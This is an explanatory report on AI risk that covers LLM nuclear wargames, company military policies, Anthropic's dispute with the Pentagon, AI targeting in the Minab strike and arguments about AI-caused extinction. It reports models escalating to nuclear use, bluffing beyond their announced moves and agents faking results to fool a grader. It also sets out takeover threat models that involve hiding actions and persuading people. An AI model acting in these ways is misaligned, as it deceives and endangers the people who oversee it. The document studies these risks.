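GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought the model was cautious. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the difference.

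The models also bluffed. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but in 60–70% of its more aggressive moves it went further than it had announced. This shows that a model can mislead a rival in a game that allows bluffing, but it is weak evidence that a model would mislead the commander it works for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer parallel, because some of them faked results to fool their own developer's grader.

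There are good reasons not to treat the games as a forecast. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side won by gaining enough territory. The rules rewarded escalation, so a person playing to win might also have used nuclear weapons. Payne compared the models with history, not with people playing the same game. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. The models also played the leaders themselves, whereas in a real crisis a model would more likely advise a human leader, who could die in the war.

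Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts on international relations, 76 of them about crises. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

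A low rate per answer is not very reassuring in a system that leaders consult throughout a crisis, even if it sounds far safer than Payne's result. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include one.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. An officer who asked once would not know that the same model might answer differently if asked again. This is a reason not to rely on such advice, whatever it recommends. For a comparison with people, Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

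### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

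These promises rule out the simplest route to disaster, in which a system launches weapons without anyone's approval. They also keep someone in place who can ask for a second source, as Petrov did. But they don't cover the advice behind the decision. A president with ten minutes to choose among three options drawn up by an AI system is formally in control, even if the best option is missing. A more useful promise would be to keep at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the same AI system as the rest, though other countries would find that hard to verify.

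### Google and OpenAI change their rules

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security.

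OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its products until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with a narrower rule against using them to harm people or develop weapons. It said that some national security work fitted its mission. That December it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million.

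Both companies dropped a limit and were then free to sell more to armed forces, as the claim about contracts predicts, but the order of events doesn't prove that money was the motive. The companies' argument also has some force. A democracy whose enemies use AI to aim missiles and drones may need AI to stop them, and a company that refuses to help leaves its own country's soldiers worse protected. A firm could reasonably change its mind after Russia invaded Ukraine. Google's promise still matters for premise 4, that the public cannot rely on the companies, because Google presented it as a principle and kept it for less than seven years.

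### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

After talks failed in the winter, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label can stop Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic. The timing looks opportunistic, but whether OpenAI accepted uses that Anthropic had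 refused depends on the terms of its contract.

Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that his use of one was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring no bad intent. The government pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. The court found it reasonable for the government to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

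The court also thought it significant that Anthropic could in theory change the model through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably grant it.

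Anthropic emphasises two restrictions, but according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development.

The Pentagon has a serious argument, even if its methods were unlawful. The government that commands the army is elected, and Anthropic is not. The 2023 pause letter objected to leaving huge decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and a company that can veto a lawful operation is an example of what it meant. But declining to sell something is not the same as commanding the army, and the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor without penalising Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company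 can keep a promise of safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation. Candour can also hurt a company. A think tank aligned with President Trump has cited Anthropic's own warnings about AI in support of the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

This is some of the best evidence against premise 4, because Anthropic kept two limits while a powerful customer was punishing it for them. It also complicates premise 5, that nobody outside the companies makes them take care. The government had plenty of power over an AI company, but used it to press for looser restrictions.

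### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

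American forces relied heavily on AI in the war on Iran. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, Palantir's Maven Smart System identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Maven draws on Claude, among other sources. The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Next Web (2026). A single team checking those targets one after another would have had 86 seconds for each, or 72 minutes if fifty teams had shared the work.

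AI's role in this strike is much less certain. In March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Futurism noted that officials called it human error, though investigators were still examining AI's role. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some staff had depended too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

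None of these reports shows that Claude picked the school. The New York Times said the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude was widely used in Iran but did not draw up target lists.

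Amodei said in June that he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but thought it had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". A company that can't see how customers use its model has to take their word that a person decided. The principle also offers less protection when that person has outdated information. Public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A shared AI system could cause the same failure in missile warning, where the person checking relies on the same bad data as the machine. Software that compared old and new photographs might have saved the school, so the case doesn't show that armies should avoid AI.

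In November the testing company Vals reported an experiment with satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025. When asked to identify military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The results support Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run weapons alone. The company called them unacceptable and said that today's best systems "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The experiment can't show who or what chose the target in February, because Anthropic released that model months after the strike.

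The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this, but in October officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. The important details are what Maven displayed to the officers who approved the strike, how old the images were, and how long anyone spent checking them.

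## Whether such harms could end in extinction

The strike on the Minab school killed more than 150 people, and a nuclear war started by a false warning could kill hundreds of millions. Extinction would require the deaths of more than eight billion, including people on remote islands, in polar research stations and aboard submarines. Showing that a serious harm could happen, even a nuclear war, is therefore far from showing that it could end in extinction.

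Some researchers have tried to connect such harms to extinction by asking how an AI system could deliberately kill everyone. Others describe ordinary harms that build up until society collapses or people lose control of it, which could be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would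 want to, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

They examined three routes. Their verdicts here are as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*:

| Route | What an AI would have to do | RAND's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Gain control of launches, or deceive the people who order them | "No plausible way" to extinction |
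| Engineered pathogens | Design, make and spread them, then kill the isolated survivors | Likelihood unknown, but "we cannot rule out the possibility" |
| Extreme greenhouse gases | Organise chemical production on a vast scale and hide it | "A true extinction threat", but AI's part in it is unclear |

If commanders were deceived into starting a nuclear war, it would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. This limits how much such deception can add to the case for extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

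For pathogens, the difficulty is reaching everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A second disease that killed 99.99% of those survivors would leave about 80. But if one person in a thousand lived somewhere that neither disease reached, eight million people would survive, however lethal the diseases were. RAND thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, so its main doubt was whether an AI could find and kill people in communities that had cut themselves off.

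The third route uses gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would make everywhere on Earth too hot to live. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but producing the gases secretly would still mean hiding an industry roughly the size of the plastics industry. Spreading production over 50 years would make each year's output easier to hide but give inspectors more time to notice it.

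RAND concluded that on any of these routes an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

An AI that lacked any one of the four abilities would fail to cause extinction. The report says that extinction is not plausible unless a person or system is deliberately trying to cause it, and that even then the obstacles are large. Vermeer adds that developers might create an AI with all four abilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

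The first requirement rules out accidental extinction by these three routes, but this is only partly reassuring because a system could aim to eliminate people without hating them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do this as a means to some other goal, since people might interfere with its plans. Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking will think this requirement hard to meet.

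The fourth obstacle is the strongest today, because power stations and data centres would soon fail without staff. It would weaken if companies built robots that could maintain them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND assumed an AI would act quickly. It argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to kill everyone, and could order some people to kill the rest, as regimes have done in past genocides. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated survivors, who can't hide for ever. But it assumes people have already lost control, and RAND's second and third requirements are largely about how an AI would reach that point.

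RAND's report acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods. A less lethal pathogen could be enough to cause extinction if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres, and a small surviving population might die in the next natural disaster. The report covers only three known threats, so it can't rule out extinction from a weapon that nobody has invented.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three don't depend on AI companies' promises, so they would help even if every company were untrustworthy.

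### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Long before an AI could run a biological attack by itself, it might help a person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

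The participants had to work out, without a protocol, how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI may have helped with some of the steps. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about 69% of the time, against 55% for the others, and finished about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

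So few people completed all three tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The study also provides little evidence about later models, since it ended in August 2025, only two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Models that make fewer mistakes with DNA could remove the obstacle that stopped many of the participants. The study also can't show how much a model would help experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They might gain much more from the same model, or they might gain little because they already know most of what it can provide. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

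The tasks were also easier than making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to design or spread a new pathogen. The trial is therefore reassuring about what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025, but it is almost irrelevant to the pathogens in RAND's study.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. This may trouble readers who distrust the companies, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the samples without knowing who had used AI, which would have made it hard to bias the result.

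### Harms that make each other worse

RAND looked for a single attacker, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI risk comes from interactions between fields such as biology, hacking and nuclear weapons, and so can't be traced to one field or one attacker. The paper draws on meetings held with the Future of Life Institute.

Bales gives the most detailed account of such interactions. He assumes that many governments and companies share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI tries to take over the world to pursue a goal such as making paperclips. He thus grants much of the sceptics' case and asks whether things could still go terribly wrong.

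His main idea is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, more people may try to overthrow an elite they cannot join, and the unrest would weaken the state. Frequent cyberattacks and disease outbreaks use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of this and have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. If a terrorist group then makes a biological weapon with an AI's help, it attacks a country that is already less able to respond.

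The individual links are believable, but the harms they connect are still fairly small. Researchers disagree over how much AI has reduced hiring, campaigns using AI have not clearly changed an election, and the beginners in the biology trial gained little. This doesn't refute Bales, who is concerned with more capable systems, but it means his model depends on forecasts of each harm as well as on the interactions between them.

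The weakest link is the last one, from a society in serious trouble to an existential catastrophe. He admits that any argument for it is speculative, and offers three possibilities:

- A few people, companies or countries gain extreme power and keep it.
- Competition forces companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until nobody is in control. The systems pursue what is easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about.
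- AI systems seize power, which is easier when they already run much of society and people are too divided to stop them.

The first two would leave people alive, perhaps in misery. The third could end in extinction. He argues that an attempt by AI systems to seize power would be more likely to succeed in a society already in crisis, but he doesn't claim to have a new argument that they would try.

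He also sets out to describe how things could go badly, so he mostly leaves out the ways in which harms might reduce one another. He does mention that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation. Something like this began in 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei and Altman to call for a slower pace, but it is unclear whether laws will follow.

### Slow erosion and a final shock

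In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes between "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, and "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society for years, until an event it could once have survived causes an "unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but together they may do irreversible damage.

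She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, attackers use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. These areas are linked, so damage in one spreads to others, much as one failed power station can black out a region.

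The argument depends on how fast people repair the damage as much as on how fast AI causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has 100 points of resilience and that a shock of 50 would destroy it once it has fewer than 50 left. If AI does 10 points of damage a year and people repair 7, the society loses 3 points a year and becomes vulnerable after 17 years. If people respond to the damage by repairing 10 points a year, it never becomes vulnerable.

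Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her feedback loops all make matters worse and that her society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people strike, protest, vote and change their minds about a technology, and he is right that this makes a smooth decline unlikely. But opposition could also do damage. He expects that fear of advanced AI might itself cause major conflict before the technology arrives, much as people who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

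Even if the erosion happens, the word "unrecoverable" is hard to justify. Survivors might still rebuild over several centuries after cities had burned and governments had disappeared. Her account ends in the permanent collapse of civilisation, which counts as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. Extinction would require a further disaster that killed the survivors, which RAND's report suggests could happen to a much smaller population.

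### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does the work and the fighting, and eventually most of the buying, institutions can do well without most people and have less reason to look after them. This argument doesn't depend on a hostile AI or a final shock.

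The same thing could happen in politics and culture. Officials who rely on AI might run an efficient state in which voting changes little. AI systems might write most of what people read, so that culture develops in ways that attract attention but benefit nobody. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to resist, because people without wages have less money for lobbying, and people without political influence find it harder to protect their wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of this could happen through current trends and incentives, without any single great advance in AI.

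The doubtful claim is that people would let the process go on until it was too late. They would begin with votes, property and control of the army, and some would use them to stop it. Jedlička makes the same complaint about this argument as about Kasirzadeh's. A defender can answer that each step might look sensible, and that a country that refused to use AI could fall behind one that used it. Countries would then be in a race like the one between AI companies, and voters who understood the danger might still be unable to stop it.

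The result would be a lasting loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds a further step, in which people who have lost their jobs to AI can't afford what they need to survive. Many could die this way, but it is less clear how everyone would, because the owners of the machines would still be rich and some people could grow their own food. For extinction to follow, the owners would have to lose control too, and the machines would then have to use the land and energy that the remaining people needed.

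People who had lost control would survive only as long as the systems that governed them left them enough to live on, and could do nothing if that changed. Losing control would therefore remove most of the protection against extinction, though it is not extinction itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause people to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

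### What researchers and forecasters were asked

The most quoted probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers took part. Different groups of them answered three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
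| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The third version describes only one way the first could come true, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% that Bengio cites and Alexander's "over half" who gave at least 10% probably come from different versions of the question in this same survey.

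None of these versions of the question is about extinction alone, so a researcher who expected gradual disempowerment and no deaths could have answered 90%. AI Impacts published its newest results, from another 1,580 researchers, in September 2026, but it collected their answers in December 2024, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that separated extinction from lesser disasters. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Their median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI were about 2% and 12%. Both groups therefore thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not end in extinction.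 The medians imply a chance of roughly one in six for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts, though dividing one median by another gives only an approximation.

In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Weeks of reading and discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

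These numbers measure opinion. We can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days by counting how often it rained, but we can't check estimates of human extinction that way, because it has never happened and would leave no one to do the checking. Axios quotes one person who says such estimates are only "gut feeling", which presumably applies to the 10–20% that Axios attributes to Hinton. Vermeer says forecasts often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, and he doubts they are much use for policy.

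Informed people can also be badly wrong about questions whose answers can be checked. Before the eight-week biology trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the three tasks. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. The forecasters overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason not to treat 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't suggest that their estimates of extinction are also too high, since forecasters can err in either direction.

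The surveys show that many people who understand AI consider the danger real, which is a useful reply to anyone who calls it science fiction. But the surveys can't establish whether the probability of extinction is 0.1% or 20%.

### How small disagreements multiply

RAND's four requirements help to explain how sensible people can end up so far apart. Suppose someone gives each requirement a probability, assuming that an AI already meets the ones before it:

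| Probability given to each requirement | Probability of all four |
| --- | --- |
| 19% | 0.13% |
| 40% | 2.6% |
| 67% | 20% |
| 80% | 41% |

The totals in the first and third rows are close to the forecasts of the institute's sceptical and worried groups. Those groups didn't reason in this way, and they were forecasting existential catastrophe in general, but the table shows how modest disagreements about each step can produce a large gap. If one person thinks each step is fairly unlikely and another thinks each is fairly likely, their totals differ by a factor of about 150. Neither total is quite a probability of extinction, because an AI that met all four requirements might still fail to cause it.

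The requirements also affect one another. An AI that can persuade people and hide its actions will find it easier to gain control of a chemical plant. If a sceptic kept 19% for the first requirement but gave 70% to each of the other three once the first was met, the total would rise from 0.13% to 6.5%. Multiplying four small numbers without considering this gives an answer that is much too low. A sceptic can also lower the total by splitting the argument into more requirements without raising the probability of each, while a pessimist can raise it by adding more routes to extinction.

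An AI company's conduct could change several of these probabilities at once. A careless company might skip tests for deception, connect a system to industrial equipment too early and fail to notice when the system's aims had gone wrong. Suppose the worried person's estimates of 67% are for a careless company, and that a careful one would reduce three of the four to 40%. The chance of meeting all four requirements would fall from 20% to about 4%. Trustworthiness would then reduce the risk greatly, but a 4% chance would still be alarming.
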